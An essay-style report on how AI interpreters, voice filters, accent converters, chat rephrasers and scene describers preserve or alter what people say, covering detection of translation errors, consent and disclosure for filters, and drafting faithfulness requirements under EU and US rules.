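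The correction also has to reach the medical record. Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to an appointment and write the notes. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* reports that scribes copied interpreters' errors into the notes in simulated appointments. If a scribe has already written "twelve weeks", a spoken correction may not remove it, so the next doctor may read the wrong figure.

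Sperber and colleagues note that a good conference interpreter may silently change "million" to "billion" when the speaker has plainly misspoken, but they ask whether users would want a machine to do the same. In a clinic, the machine shouldn't make such corrections. A patient who misstates her dose may be taking the wrong dose, so the system should translate what she said and, at most, note that the figure looks unusual.

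### Whether a system can tell when it is wrong

All of these signals, apart from reading back, depend on the system detecting its own doubt. The simplest measure comes from the probabilities that a model assigns to words as it produces them. For a translation of *n* words, *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, of a source *x*, the average log-probability is:

score = (1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *y*₁ … *y*ᵢ₋₁, *x*)

A score near zero means that the model assigned every word a high probability, given the source and the words before it. A very negative score means that it assigned some words a low probability.

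This worked fairly well on older systems. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2023), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, compared ways of detecting hallucinations in German–English translations and found that this score did about as well as methods that used a correct translation as a reference. But the score measures how expected a word was, not whether the speaker said it. A stock phrase that appeared thousands of times in the training data may get a high probability even when the audio barely supports it.

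More recent evidence is less encouraging. *HALAS* (2026) provides human labels for inventions by seven current speech recognisers in natural recordings. Earlier researchers had mostly tested their detectors on recordings without speech or with artificial damage. The detectors tested for *HALAS* had difficulty identifying inventions in natural speech, including one based on perplexity, which is closely related to the score above. Vasileva, who studied translations at a language services company, also found that the company's automatic quality checks missed some of the material that language models had added.

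Systems might improve by checking which parts of the audio a model draws on for each word, as *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs* does. A word with no corresponding sound is suspicious even if the model gave it a high probability. This check might catch an invented rash, but it would help less with *buscar*, where the system had the right words and translated them poorly.

### Whether listeners heed warnings

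Even a reliable warning is useless if people ignore it. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (2023), Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues asked doctors to decide whether to give patients machine-translated discharge instructions. Automatic quality scores helped the doctors decide which translations to rely on. Seeing the text translated back into English helped them catch more of the clinically harmful errors, which the scores often missed. The doctors had written text and time to think, so people in a live conversation would probably do worse.

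The wording of an answer also affects how readily people accept it. In a 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still followed some of its wrong answers. There is little comparable research on live interpreting, and Sperber and colleagues list signalling uncertainty in speech translation as underexplored.

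Warnings become less useful when there are too many of them. Suppose an appointment contains 200 sentences and the system gets four of them seriously wrong. A detector that catches three of the four, and wrongly flags 5% of the good sentences, would interrupt about 13 times, ten of them needlessly. At five seconds each, the interruptions would take little more than a minute. The bigger problem is that the doctor would learn to ignore them. This has happened in hospitals with computerised drug alerts. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of them.

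The system could interrupt only for doubts about numbers, negation, drug names, allergies and consent, and mark lesser doubts silently in the transcript. If 40 of the 200 sentences contained these details, the same detector would raise about two false alarms instead of ten. It would miss some errors elsewhere, such as a softened complaint, but the doctor would have reason to take each interruption seriously.

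Because detectors miss errors, what the deployer tells people beforehand matters more. Apple's advice to check important information applies to every language and every conversation, so it can't help anyone decide whether to use the system. But a hospital that had run a test like Feinberg's could tell a doctor before an appointment that the app had made a clinically significant error in 8 of 14 Burmese passages and 2 of 14 Spanish ones. Few doctors who knew that would use it to explain a prescription in Burmese. The patient should get the same information in her own language, in a translation that a person has checked.

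## Filters that someone has asked for

Sometimes people want the source changed. A call-centre worker may not want to hear shouting, and a diner may want to hear a friend across the table but not the rest of the restaurant. Softening speech can deceive a listener who hasn't asked for it. Asking for the filter can remove the deception, but mainly for the person who asked, and the filter usually affects someone else too.

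### SoftVoice and angry callers

The Japanese telecoms company SoftBank began selling SoftVoice to call centres in February 2026. The software analyses features of a caller's voice, such as pitch and intensity, and makes aggressive voices sound calmer to the worker without changing the words. SoftBank (2026) reports that softened voices scored over 30% lower than the originals on an index of perceived anger, with no measurable negative effect on call quality or the time workers spent on calls.

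The case for SoftVoice is that it protects workers. Lu's *Japan telecoms giant creates AI filter that calms angry customer voices* cites a 2024 survey of about 30,000 staff in service and other jobs, conducted by Japan's biggest union. It found that 46.8% had experienced customers' anger or intimidation in the previous two years. Japanese employers have had to take measures against such harassment since October 2026.

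Call centres could let workers hang up on anyone who shouts, but this would also cut off people with good reason to complain. A SoftBank official quoted in Asia News Network's *Japan’s SoftBank launches AI service for call centres* (2026) argues that harassment and legitimate complaints are often hard to tell apart, so it is effective to remove just the upsetting element and keep the content.

The same article reports that employees' "mental burdens" fell by over 30% in pilot trials. SoftBank's own figure measures how angry the voices sounded rather than the burden on employees, who may find an insult just as hurtful in a calm voice.

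Anger also carries information. Edwards (2024) objects in *SoftBank plans to cancel out angry customer voices using AI* that customers are sometimes angry because a company has treated them badly, and that ignoring their anger could backfire. Tone matters within a single call too, because a man whose elderly mother has been without a phone for a week needs a different response from someone mildly annoyed about a bill, and a routine apology may enrage him.

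SoftBank's developers partly accepted this, since the version Edwards described kept a slight element of anger. How useful that is depends on how the software treats different callers. If it makes everyone sound about 30% less angry, the angriest caller still sounds angriest, and workers can learn to adjust. If it brings everyone down to the same mild irritation, workers can't tell who is furious. An average cut of 30% could result from either. A bar on the screen showing how loudly the caller was really speaking would help in both cases, without making the worker listen to it.

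Callers may not know about the filter. SoftVoice can play automated warnings to abusive callers, but SoftBank's announcement doesn't mention a message telling callers that the worker hears an altered voice. Someone who raises his voice to show that a problem is urgent will assume that the worker heard the urgency. Many companies already tell callers that they record calls, and could add a sentence about the filter.

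SoftVoice also records calls, and SoftBank doesn't say whether the recordings contain the original voice or the softened one. This would matter if a company accused a caller of abuse, or a caller complained that a worker had ignored her obvious distress. Blake (2026) reports in *CCTS Asks CRTC for Clearer Telecom Complaint Records* that Canada's telecoms complaints body finds disputed charges harder to resolve when call recordings are missing. A softened recording could be worse than a missing one, because whoever judged the dispute might mistake it for the original.

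### Converting accents

Unlike SoftVoice, which changes what a company's own workers hear, accent conversion usually changes what its customers hear. Software from the American company Sanas shifts a call-centre worker's pronunciation towards a standard North American or British one in about 200 milliseconds, while keeping the voice's pitch and timbre. CX Today's *Teleperformance Uses AI to Neutralize Indian Call Center Agent Accents* reports that 12 of the top 20 customer-service outsourcing companies have worked with Sanas.

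In *'The goal is not to erase accents'*, Shawn Zhang, one of its founders, told Canadian HR Reporter that the idea came from a friend in a call centre whose pay fell after customers complained about his accent. Zhang compares the software to noise cancellation. The comparison works for a customer who only wants to understand the answer, but customers also infer things from an accent, such as which country the worker is in, that they don't infer from background noise.

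Accent-masking software has been called deceptive because it can give customers a false belief about where a worker is. In April 2026 Roch LeBlanc of Unifor, a Canadian union, told a parliamentary committee that a big telecoms company was masking the accents of its offshore workers and that this altered how customers perceived them, according to Global News. Telus Digital uses such software, but a spokesman told Canadian HR Reporter that it wasn't doing so on calls with Telus subscribers in Canada. He also promised clearer disclosure to customers. In the United States, the FCC has asked for comments on requiring providers to disclose when a foreign call centre is handling a call, which would correct the false belief about location regardless of the worker's accent.

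The other main objection is that accent masking is discriminatory. Two linguists make this argument in *Accentism for profit?* (Babel and Cardoso, 2026), where they compare masking to glasses that change people's skin tone. They add that strong accents are not necessarily hard to understand, and that listeners get better at understanding an accent by hearing it. If they are right, it would be wrong for a company to impose the filter, even if it were completely open about doing so. Some workers welcome the filter as protection against abuse, which is a good reason to let each of them decide. According to Zhang, some of Sanas's clients prefer to turn it on for everybody.

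Krisp, another American company, lets listeners convert the accents they hear. The software runs on the listener's own computer, so nobody else hears the change, and the listener can switch it off at any time, according to SiliconANGLE's *Krisp launches listener-side, real-time accent conversion* (2026). Krisp says it doesn't impose a single standard of speech, but the product's launch post, Messina's *Krisp Accent Conversion*, advertises conversion into "neutral American English".

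A listener who turns on an accent converter himself isn't deceived by it, but it can still harm the speaker if it garbles her words. *AccentCanvas* (2026) compares several accent converters and finds that the one that best matched the requested accent also caused more mistakes when a speech recognition program transcribed its output. People may understand the converted speech better than the program did, but when they don't, they will probably think the speaker misspoke.

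### Rewriting abuse

Roblox, an online gaming platform popular with children, used to replace swearing in text chat with hash signs. In March 2026 it began rephrasing the message instead, because the hash signs were hard to follow and interrupted games, according to Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026). For example, "Hurry TF up!" becomes "Hurry up!" (Techdirt, *Roblox Rolls Out AI-Powered Real-Time Rephrasing Of Profanity Within Chat*). Everyone in the chat gets a notice that the text has changed, and the sender can also see what the system removed, according to Gaming Amigos.

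A notice marks this change, so the other players know he broke the rule on profanity, though they don't know exactly what he typed. Without the notice, they would think he had spoken politely. Even with it, they have to rely on Roblox to keep the rest of his meaning.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites*, tested whether language models can remove the abusive words from a message while keeping its anger. In their example, a customer complains about a slow delivery using words like "trash" and "idiot". A simple filter blocks the message, while a model may make it so polite that the company misjudges how dissatisfied the customer is.

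The researchers collected 1,556 abusive Chinese messages and paired each with a clean version that was still angry. Another model, Qwen-Max, drafted the clean versions. Three native speakers accepted 482 drafts and corrected 1,085, and a final check removed a few. They also threw out 2,856 messages as too toxic to rewrite. The researchers had already excluded hate speech and attacks on groups, because removing the attack from a message that consists of one leaves little to rewrite.

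They then asked 17 models to rewrite the messages, and a program sorted the results by tone. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Still abusive | Abuse removed, feeling kept | Too polite |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 18% | 67% | 15% |
| **OpenAI o1** | 39% | 57% | 5% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| **Llama 3 8B** | 35% | 43% | 22% |

All of these models are old now, and newer ones probably do better. There is also a trade-off between leaving abuse in a message and making it too polite. OpenAI's o1 rarely made a message too polite, but it left in far more abuse than GPT-4o did. A company that tests its filter only for leftover abuse will therefore tend to choose one that makes messages too polite.

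The researchers also showed people 100 pairs of rewrites, one that kept the feeling and one that was over-polite. In 79 pairs, people judged that the version that kept the feeling better preserved the writer's intent. This doesn't mean that they would rather receive that version.

Rewriting speech is harder to do honestly than rewriting text, because the software would have to imitate a player's voice saying something he never said. Intel's Bleep, demonstrated in 2021, muted abusive words in voice chat instead. Players used sliders to choose how much of each type of abuse they heard, including misogyny and racism. Many people mocked the idea of asking for "some" racism. But the filter was fairly honest, since players chose the settings and could hear where words had been muted.

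### Hearing one voice

In *Look Once to Hear* (2024), Veluri and colleagues explain how the University of Washington headphones pick out one person's voice. The wearer faces that person and presses a button. Because the person's voice reaches both microphones at the same time, the software can tell it from voices to either side and learn what it sounds like. The software keeps playing that voice after the wearer looks away. It can fail if another loud voice comes from the same direction.

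The wearer can hardly be deceived about a silence he asked for, but he may miss something important. An earlier system from the same laboratory let people choose which of 20 types of sound to hear, including sirens. A stranger shouting "Watch out, there's a bike!" is more difficult, because the headphones are meant to remove strangers' voices. They could let through any sudden shout, but the wearer would then have less quiet.

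A filter can also mislead people other than its user. A waiter who asks a question and gets no answer may think the customer is rude. A small light on the headphones would show him that the customer can't hear him, if enough people knew what it meant.

### What scene describers leave out

Blind people have had descriptions of their surroundings filtered without asking for it. In July 2023 Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* on Jonathan Mosen, a blind man who had been testing AI descriptions in the Be My Eyes app. The app stopped describing people's faces and told him it had obscured them for privacy. Mosen was disappointed because he thought he should have the same access to information as a sighted person.

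OpenAI, whose model produced the descriptions, acknowledged the demand in its 2023 system card for GPT-4V, a report on the model's risks. It said testers repeatedly asked about their own faces and those of people they met or saw on social media. The company worried about privacy and biased or mistaken descriptions.

Its privacy concern applies much more strongly to identifying people than to describing them. A sighted person on a bus can see that the man opposite is smiling, but can't see his name. An app that described the smile to a blind passenger would tell her only what the other passengers can already see, but telling her his name would give her more than they have and intrude on his privacy.

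Bennett and colleagues interviewed screen reader users who were also people of colour, non-binary or transgender for *It's Complicated* (2021), asking how image descriptions should treat race, gender and disability. These details can matter to a blind user, but a model that guesses them from a photograph may misrepresent the person in it. Describing what is visible, such as "short grey hair and a long skirt", avoids some of this guessing.

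Nudity and injury raise a different problem, because the user may be the person in the picture. A blind man might want to know whether a cut on his leg looks infected, or whether his trousers have split. A blind woman might want to know whether a stranger has sent her an explicit photograph. The reply "This image contains nudity, which I can't describe" would tell her, but "a man sitting on a bed" would hide the nudity and give her no reason to ask anyone else.

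Mosen's app was at least honest in this sense, because it told him what it was withholding. But an app can be open about its filter and still be unfair to the people who depend on it. A better default for adults would be to warn them that an image contains nudity or injury and describe it if they ask.

### Removing things from view

Smart glasses could also hide things from sighted people, which researchers call diminished reality. Steve Mann, one of its pioneers, experimented around 2000 with eyewear that could replace advertisements with something the wearer preferred. In 2025 the Belgian developer Stijn Spanhove showed an app for Snap's smart glasses that covered advertisements with red rectangles.

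The rectangle is ugly, but it lets the wearer know that something is behind it. To make an object vanish completely, the software has to fill the space with something else. It can use a real view of the background from another camera or an earlier moment, as Flores and Belongie did in 2010 when they removed pedestrians from Google Street View and filled each gap from a neighbouring photograph. If no such view exists, the software has to make up a plausible background. Visual filters therefore often have to invent something, whereas sound filters can leave silence. If glasses replace a parked van with empty road, the wearer may step out in front of a cyclist whom the software hadn't detected.

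People seem to want some trace of what a filter removes. In *Towards Understanding Diminished Reality* (2022), Cheng and colleagues compared ways of removing or altering objects. Participants liked fading objects out, and appreciated reminders of what was there, such as an outline. They were more comfortable losing sight of their surroundings in tasks that involved little movement. An outline would be enough for a messy desk or a billboard, but it would be a poor way to treat a homeless person, who may want to ask the wearer for help.

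### Who chose the filter

Much depends on whether the person who chose a filter is also the person whose perception it changes.

| Who chose | Example | Who may not have agreed |
|---|---|---|
| **Listener** | A manager uses Krisp to convert colleagues' accents | The colleagues |
| **Speaker** | A customer hides his emotions from a voice assistant | The company that runs the assistant |
| **Deployer** | Roblox rephrases swearing | The players on both sides |
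| **Employer** | A call centre installs SoftVoice | The callers, and perhaps the workers |
| **Parent** | A father sets his son's headset to mute slurs | The son and the people talking to him |

Filters are least likely to deceive when listeners choose them, because the listener knows that the result isn't the original, and most likely to deceive when speakers choose them, often to hide something from the listener. Hiding something isn't always wrong. Someone who asks a voice assistant for the weather, for example, has no duty to reveal their mood to the company that runs it. *Emotionless* (2019) describes an early filter that disguised the emotion in people's voices before a voice assistant heard them. It cut the accuracy of emotion recognition by 96%, but resulted in a word error rate of 35%.

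Employers and parents choose filters for other people. A parent may do this for a young child, but a 15-year-old should at least know that their headset is muting things. An employer has less excuse for not asking its workers, because they are adults.

### Conditions for an honest filter

A filter can avoid deceiving people, or limit the harm if something goes wrong, by meeting five conditions:

1. The person whose perception changes knows about the filter and agrees to it.
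2. She can notice when it is acting.
3. The original can be recovered.
4. Signs of danger get through.
5. The filter does not misrepresent the speaker to others.

Whether a filter deceives someone depends more on whether they know it is on than on whether they agreed to it. A call-centre worker who would lose her job if she refused SoftVoice hasn't freely agreed to it. But if she knows it is on, she won't mistake a softened voice for a calm one, so her employer may be treating her unfairly without deceiving her.

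She also needs the second condition, because she can't tell from a general warning which callers' voices the software has softened. A caller who sounds mildly annoyed may be mildly annoyed or screaming. Noise-cancelling headphones don't need such a signal, since they always do the same thing and the wearer can hear the difference when he takes them off.

Those headphones fail the third condition because the noise they remove can't be recovered. Nobody minds, so the condition is too strict. It should apply only where someone may later be judged on what they said or how they said it, as in a customer's complaint or a player's suspension. Keeping originals also reduces privacy, and a private earbud shouldn't record strangers just in case there is a dispute.

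The fourth condition concerns what the person agreed to. Someone who asks for quiet hasn't agreed to miss a fire alarm. Sirens and alarms are fairly easy to recognise, but SoftVoice has a harder task, because a frightened caller may be as loud and shrill as an angry one. If it softens the voice of a frightened caller reporting a gas leak, he won't sound urgent to the worker.

The main risk to speakers is misrepresentation, which a private filter seldom causes until the listener passes on what she heard. For example, a worker using SoftVoice might sincerely but wrongly tell her supervisor that a caller "didn't seem very upset". SoftVoice could avoid most of this by showing the caller's original volume, keeping the original recording and telling callers about the filter.

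### A user who never wants to hear criticism

Suppose a novelist asks his earbud to remove all criticism of him, much as many writers already avoid their reviews. If a stranger at a party tells him that his last book was dull and he hears only a soft chime, nobody has been badly wronged, because he knows about the filter and chose it. Without the chime, he might gradually come to believe that everyone liked the book, even though he once knew why he heard no criticism.

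Suppose the user manages a building site. An engineer tells him, "Your plan is careless, and that crane will tip over." This is criticism, so the filter removes it. The engineer thinks she has warned him, so she may not warn anyone else. The filter has failed the user and also deceived the engineer, who never agreed to it.

The difference is that the engineer relies on the manager having heard her, whereas the stranger at the party doesn't rely on the novelist for anything. A filter can't always tell such cases apart. It could remove insults and keep the substance, so the manager hears that the crane will tip over but not that he is careless. If he insists on hearing no criticism, the filter should tell people that it isn't passing on what they say.

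### A negotiator who wants to sound polite

A British buyer is negotiating with a Mexican supplier through an AI interpreter. She knows she gets rude under pressure, so she tells the system to make everything she says politer in Spanish. The words are hers, and she could have chosen politer ones herself. Negotiators have no duty to show their tempers, so if she may hide her irritation through self-restraint, it seems she may also use software to hide it.

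The supplier, however, believes he is hearing an interpretation. When she says "I'm not paying that. It's a ridiculous price," he hears "I would find it difficult to accept that price." He offers 2% off, thinking she is nearly persuaded. She thinks he is mocking her. She agreed to sound polite, but neither of them agreed to turn a refusal into a hesitation, and she can't tell that this has happened because she doesn't speak Spanish.

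The system could show her a politer English version before it translates anything: "I can't pay that. It's far too high." If she approves it, the supplier hears a faithful translation of what she chose to say. This is slower, but negotiators can usually spare a few seconds.

If she prefers to give a general instruction, the system should introduce itself to the supplier as her assistant, not an interpreter, and say that it rephrases what she says. It should also keep every offer, refusal and threat as strong as she made it. An interpreter hired by both sides could accept her instruction only if the supplier agreed.

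The same applies to her voice. *Emotion-Aware Prefix* (2026) reports a method that raised the accuracy of emotion conversion from 47.5% to 91.2% while keeping the words and the speaker's identity. A calm voice might only hide her bad mood. If she asked for a frightened voice to persuade the supplier that her company was about to collapse, the filter would be helping her deceive him.

### Autonomy and shared facts

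People who defend filters can appeal to autonomy. Adults decide which newspapers to read, which neighbours to talk to and when to wear earplugs. A woman who has been harassed in the street has good reason to want to hear less of it, and a developer would be presumptuous to insist that she hear every word for her own good. On this view, a filter that its user chose and understands needs no further justification.

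This argument is convincing when the effects stay with the user, but weaker when they reach other people, as in the case of the engineer's warning. Some effects also build up slowly. If thousands of customers convert every unfamiliar accent, they will get less practice at understanding those accents, and speakers who don't use a converter may find it harder to be understood.

Filters could also erode the facts that people share. Suppose a town is voting on whether to build a shelter, and half of its residents wear glasses that remove rough sleepers from view. Those residents may sincerely wonder what the shelter is for. People can already take another route to work or skip the local news, but the glasses would make the problem worse. Wearers would see empty pavement and think they had seen the street, whereas someone who takes another route knows he hasn't.

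Worries about losing shared facts are a good reason to make filters mark what they hide, but a poor reason to ban them, since people already filter so much of what they see and hear. A resident whose filter showed a grey outline in a doorway every morning would at least know that someone was sleeping there.

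## Writing a faithfulness requirement

Suppose a hospital's contract for an AI interpreter requires only that the system "translate accurately." A patient says, "I stopped those damn pills because they made me faint," and the doctor hears, "I stopped the medication because it made me feel unwell." The hospital complains, and the developer replies that the translation is accurate because the patient did stop taking the pills due to a side effect. The contract can't settle the dispute because it doesn't specify whether the system must preserve swearing or how much detail it may drop, as when "faint" becomes "unwell."

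A usable faithfulness requirement settles in advance the questions engineers would otherwise have to decide themselves, such as whether the system waits for a verb that comes late in the sentence, keeps an "um", or shortens what was said when a doctor asks for the short version. It should be specific enough that two testers who check the same recording separately will usually reach the same verdict.

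### From a wish to a rule

"Translate numbers accurately" is narrower, but testers could still disagree about whether "about ten days" accurately translates "eleven days". A better rule would be: "The system delivers every number, unit, date and negation the speaker says. It may change the form of a number but not its value or precision." *Media docena* ("half a dozen") may then become "six", but "eleven days" has to stay eleven. A weight in pounds stays in pounds, because converting it usually means rounding.

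The rule should also cover who may authorise a change, how the listener learns of it, and whether anyone stores the source. The table lists these details for seven features.

| Feature | Permitted change | Who may authorise it | How the listener learns of it | Is the source stored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Content** | Leaving out repetition and small talk | The listener, if the speaker knows | An announcement, with the full text available | Yes, for as long as the short version |
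| **Numbers and negation** | None, except in form | Nobody | Not applicable | Yes, until both sides have checked them |
| **Force** | Rewording before translation | The speaker, who approves the new words | No mark needed, because she chose the words | No |
| **Register** | Masking swear words and slurs | The listener, or a parent or teacher for a child | A tone, or asterisks on a screen | Yes, if someone may be judged on it |
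| **Vocal tone** | A calmer voice | The listener, if the speaker knows | A note such as "raised voice" | Yes, if someone may be judged on it |
| **Hesitations** | Removing a stutter | The speaker | A note that the system has edited her speech | No |
| **Speaker identity** | A synthetic voice, different for each person | The speaker, if it copies her own voice | A label such as "the daughter" | No |

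The deployer can't authorise any of these changes. A hospital may decide which settings to offer, but it can't switch them on for other people, so a hidden instruction to make patients sound courteous would breach the requirement.

Lopez Vera points out that AI systems may translate the same term differently within one conversation, which can confuse a patient about her diagnosis or medicines. The rule on content should therefore require one translation for each drug or illness, unless the speaker uses a different word. Lopez Vera also describes translations that make cautious medical advice sound definite, which would break the rule on force.

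"Stored" needs a definition too. Lopez Vera warns that most commercial systems send speech to servers outside the clinic, where a company might keep it without consent or use it to train other models. A hospital could require that recordings be stored on equipment it controls, deleted by a fixed date and not used for training without the patient's permission.

The requirement should also list the conditions in which the system must meet it. Slides by the Interpreting SAFE-AI Task Force (2024) give a useful set of hard cases, including half-expressed thoughts, stroke patients' speech, children's talk, noisy rooms and several people speaking at once. For each, the contract should state whether the system must meet the requirement or hand over to a human interpreter.

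### Full, condensed and filtered modes

The permitted changes fall into three modes, each with its own test.

- In **full** mode, the system keeps all seven features, and anything missing or altered is an error.
- In **condensed** mode, it may leave out whatever the listener could recover or doesn't need for a decision. Any other omission is an error.
- In **filtered** mode, it may change one named feature, such as vocal tone. It has to treat the others as it would in full mode, so a swearing filter that also lost a date would fail.

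Full mode should be the default because listeners who get too little detail don't know that anything is missing, so they have no reason to ask for more. If they get too much, they notice at once and can ask for less.

The system should announce any other mode to both sides before that mode starts. If the doctor has chosen condensed mode, the patient needs to hear, in Spanish, that the doctor will get a shortened version of what she says. She can then object, or repeat the point she most wants him to hear.

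Many users, however, want ease more than completeness. A deaf employee in her sixth hour of captioned meetings may want the decisions without every "um" and digression. Most people never change a default, so making full mode the default would impose the designers' idea of a good conversation on users who might prefer something else. Some would find it so tiring that they stopped using the system, and would then get less of the conversation than they would have in condensed mode.

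This is a good reason to let the default vary with the setting. A museum's tour app could start in condensed mode and tell visitors so, because they lose little if they miss a joke about the architect. It is a weaker reason in a hospital, where shortening answers to suit the doctor removes the patient's words and can put her at a disadvantage. Systems can also make full renderings less tiring without cutting them, for example by offering a summary afterwards.

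### A specification for one appointment

Suppose the patient comes to her appointment with her daughter and son. The interpreter is in full mode. It begins, in both languages: "This is an AI interpreter provided by the hospital. It translates everything it hears, including what you say to each other. Any of you can pause it."

| Source | What the doctor must hear | Permitted change | Mark | Storage |
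|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dose.** Patient: *Tomo media pastilla de cinco miligramos.* | "I take half a five-milligram tablet." | None | If in doubt: "The interpreter is checking the dose." | Until the patient and doctor have confirmed it |
| **Insult.** Patient: *Su colega es un cabrón.* | "Your colleague is a bastard." | The doctor may ask to have swear words masked | A tone in place of the word, and "insult" on his phone | Until the time for a complaint has passed, if she agrees |
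| **Aside.** Daughter to patient: *No le cuentes lo de la caída.* | "Don't tell him about the fall." | The family may pause the interpreter first | A label, "daughter to patient", or "The family has paused the interpreter." | As for the insult, but nothing during a pause |
| **Threat.** Son: *Si no la atiende hoy, le parto la cara.* | "If you don't see her today, I'll smash your face in." | None, in any mode | The label "son", and "raised voice" if the audio doesn't convey it | As for the insult, or longer if the doctor reports it |

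The system shouldn't do the arithmetic and give the doctor "2.5 milligrams". Some tablets are unsafe to split, and he can't warn her if he doesn't know she is splitting them.

### When two rules collide

No system can always be complete, private and fast. If it can't follow every rule at once, it should give priority in this order:

1. Honour a pause.
2. Pass on signs of immediate danger.
3. Get numbers, negation and consent right.
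4. Deliver everything else.
5. Keep up with the conversation.

The list leaves out the duty to mark changes because the system should always meet it. Even when the system is short of time, it can at least alert the doctor that it has missed something.

Ranking a pause above danger carries a risk, because the son could make his threat while the interpreter is off. But the system could catch that threat only by listening during the pause, which would deceive the family about their privacy. The doctor also loses something if the daughter uses the pause to tell her mother to hide the fall. He would have lost it anyway if they had talked in the corridor, and here he at least knows that they spoke in private.

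The system should report possible danger before it has confirmed the exact meaning, because a false alarm does little harm. If it detects what may be *No puedo respirar* ("I can't breathe"), it should translate that immediately and check afterwards. In the son's threat, *le* can mean "your" or "his". If the system can't determine whose face he means, it should translate the threat first and then explain the ambiguity.

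Speed is the lowest priority. When the patient talks so fast that the translation falls far behind, the system should ask her to pause, as a court interpreter would, rather than drop sentences to catch up. The US health regulation *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires language assistance to be accurate and timely and to protect the patient's privacy and independent decision-making, but it doesn't rank these aims.

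Storage also conflicts with privacy. The missing record in the Kansas search case is a good argument for recording conversations about consent, but a patient may refuse to be recorded. The hospital should then delete everything it has stored from the conversation and use a qualified human interpreter for any decision about treatment. The interpreter could later testify about what the patient and doctor said. The regulations bar hospitals from relying on adult relatives, such as the patient's daughter, to interpret, except briefly in an emergency or when the patient requests it in private with a qualified interpreter present.

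The requirement deliberately has no exception for dangerous truths. An interpreter who leaves out an insult at a military checkpoint makes that choice in an emergency and can answer for it later. A written exception would let software decide, in thousands of conversations, which listeners can't be trusted with what was said.

### What toolkits and laws demand

The most detailed guidance for buyers is the *AI Interpreting Solutions Evaluation Toolkit*, which the SAFE AI Task Force wrote with the Coalition for Sign Language Equity in Technology (CoSET), a Deaf-led advocacy group. They released Part A in August 2025, with five checklists covering an organisation's readiness, its setting, the risks, the vendor and the request for bids. The checklist for the request for bids includes template language that requires a pilot and human backup (SAFE AI Task Force, 2025).

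Part A of the toolkit helps an organisation decide whether to use AI for a particular conversation, on a five-point scale from "no risk" to "high risk". Slator's *AI Interpreting Solutions Evaluation Toolkit* notes that each organisation defines low and high risk for itself. This suits institutions with very different needs, but a hospital under pressure to save money can class many conversations as low risk. A specification like the one above would fit better in Part B, which is to cover performance metrics and what buyers should expect of a model. Part C is to cover the law. In March 2026, on the Localization Today podcast episode *Inside the AI Interpreting Solutions Evaluation Toolkit* (2026), the toolkit's creators were still introducing Part A as newly launched.

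The risk framework proposed in 2026 builds on the same toolkit. Its central principle is "Deaf-Safe", meaning that technology should expand access without causing harmful or dangerous miscommunication, according to MultiLingual's *CoSET SAFE AI Task Force Proposes a Risk Framework for Automated Interpreting*. The task force was due to present the framework in April at a summit on sign language and AI. Boston University's *The First SLxAI Summit on Sign Language Technology* counts 220 participants, most of them Deaf, as well as staff from Apple, Google DeepMind and the FCC. The principle is a sound test of whether to deploy a system, but testers would still need to agree on what counts as harmful. Otherwise, a system that softens a complaint might pass because nobody was injured.

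#### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets transparency duties and has applied since August 2, 2026. It requires providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated audio, images, video and text. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

These duties mostly don't apply to translation. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exempt transcripts of conversations and AI translations of text from marking, as minor alterations that leave the meaning intact. Summaries need to be marked, as do paraphrases that change style, structure and meaning, and realistic speech in a specific person's voice. This distinction is close to the one between full and condensed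 mode. By the same reasoning, a translation that turned "bastard" into "wasn't very kind" should lose its exemption, because the Commission counts changes to style and intent as well as meaning.

Even then, the doctor might notice nothing, since a machine-readable mark needn't be audible. The guidelines may also exempt live content that nobody records, if marking isn't technically feasible and the people exposed to it know that it is AI-generated. A doctor who knew this still wouldn't know whether the system had softened a sentence.

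Article 50 separately requires providers to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission's guidelines exclude automated translation tools from this duty because they don't converse with anyone. An interpreter that asks the patient "Did you say two weeks or twelve?" arguably does converse, so asking for clarification may bring it under the duty. Even where the duty doesn't apply, the guidelines are a good model for announcing a mode. They recommend a spoken statement at the start and reminders in longer conversations, and they consider a tone alone or a notice buried in the terms and conditions insufficient.

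They also give developers a reason to display "raised voice" rather than "angry". A system designed to infer emotions from someone's voice counts as emotion recognition. The Act bans some uses of emotion recognition and classes the rest as high-risk, and it requires deployers to tell the people exposed to such a system.

#### American hospitals and courts

US health regulations require human review of critical machine-translated text. In a December 2024 letter, the health department said this review can wait in an emergency, but a qualified translator must do it as soon as practicable. In the letter, it also said patients should be warned that a machine-translated document may contain errors. Earlier that year, the department had declined to require human review of every machine-translated text or to make hospitals notify patients when they use machine translation (Nguyen, 2026, *AI In Healthcare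 Translation And Interpretive Services*).

It is unclear how the post-editing requirement applies to live speech. The US health department defines machine translation as text-based, sometimes with audio input or output, according to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*. A cascade fits that definition because it translates a transcript, but a direct speech-to-speech model may not. A hospital would gain little from using a direct model to avoid the requirement, because it must still offer a qualified interpreter.

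Nguyen, a lawyer, thinks the federal rules neither clearly include nor exclude AI. Some states have added their own rules. Texas requires disclosure when AI is used in healthcare, and California requires AI communications that no human has reviewed to carry a disclaimer. A California bill, AB 1242, which was pending in the state Senate in May 2026, would exclude AI without human review from the definition of a qualified interpreter. None of these measures specifies which features of speech a system must preserve.

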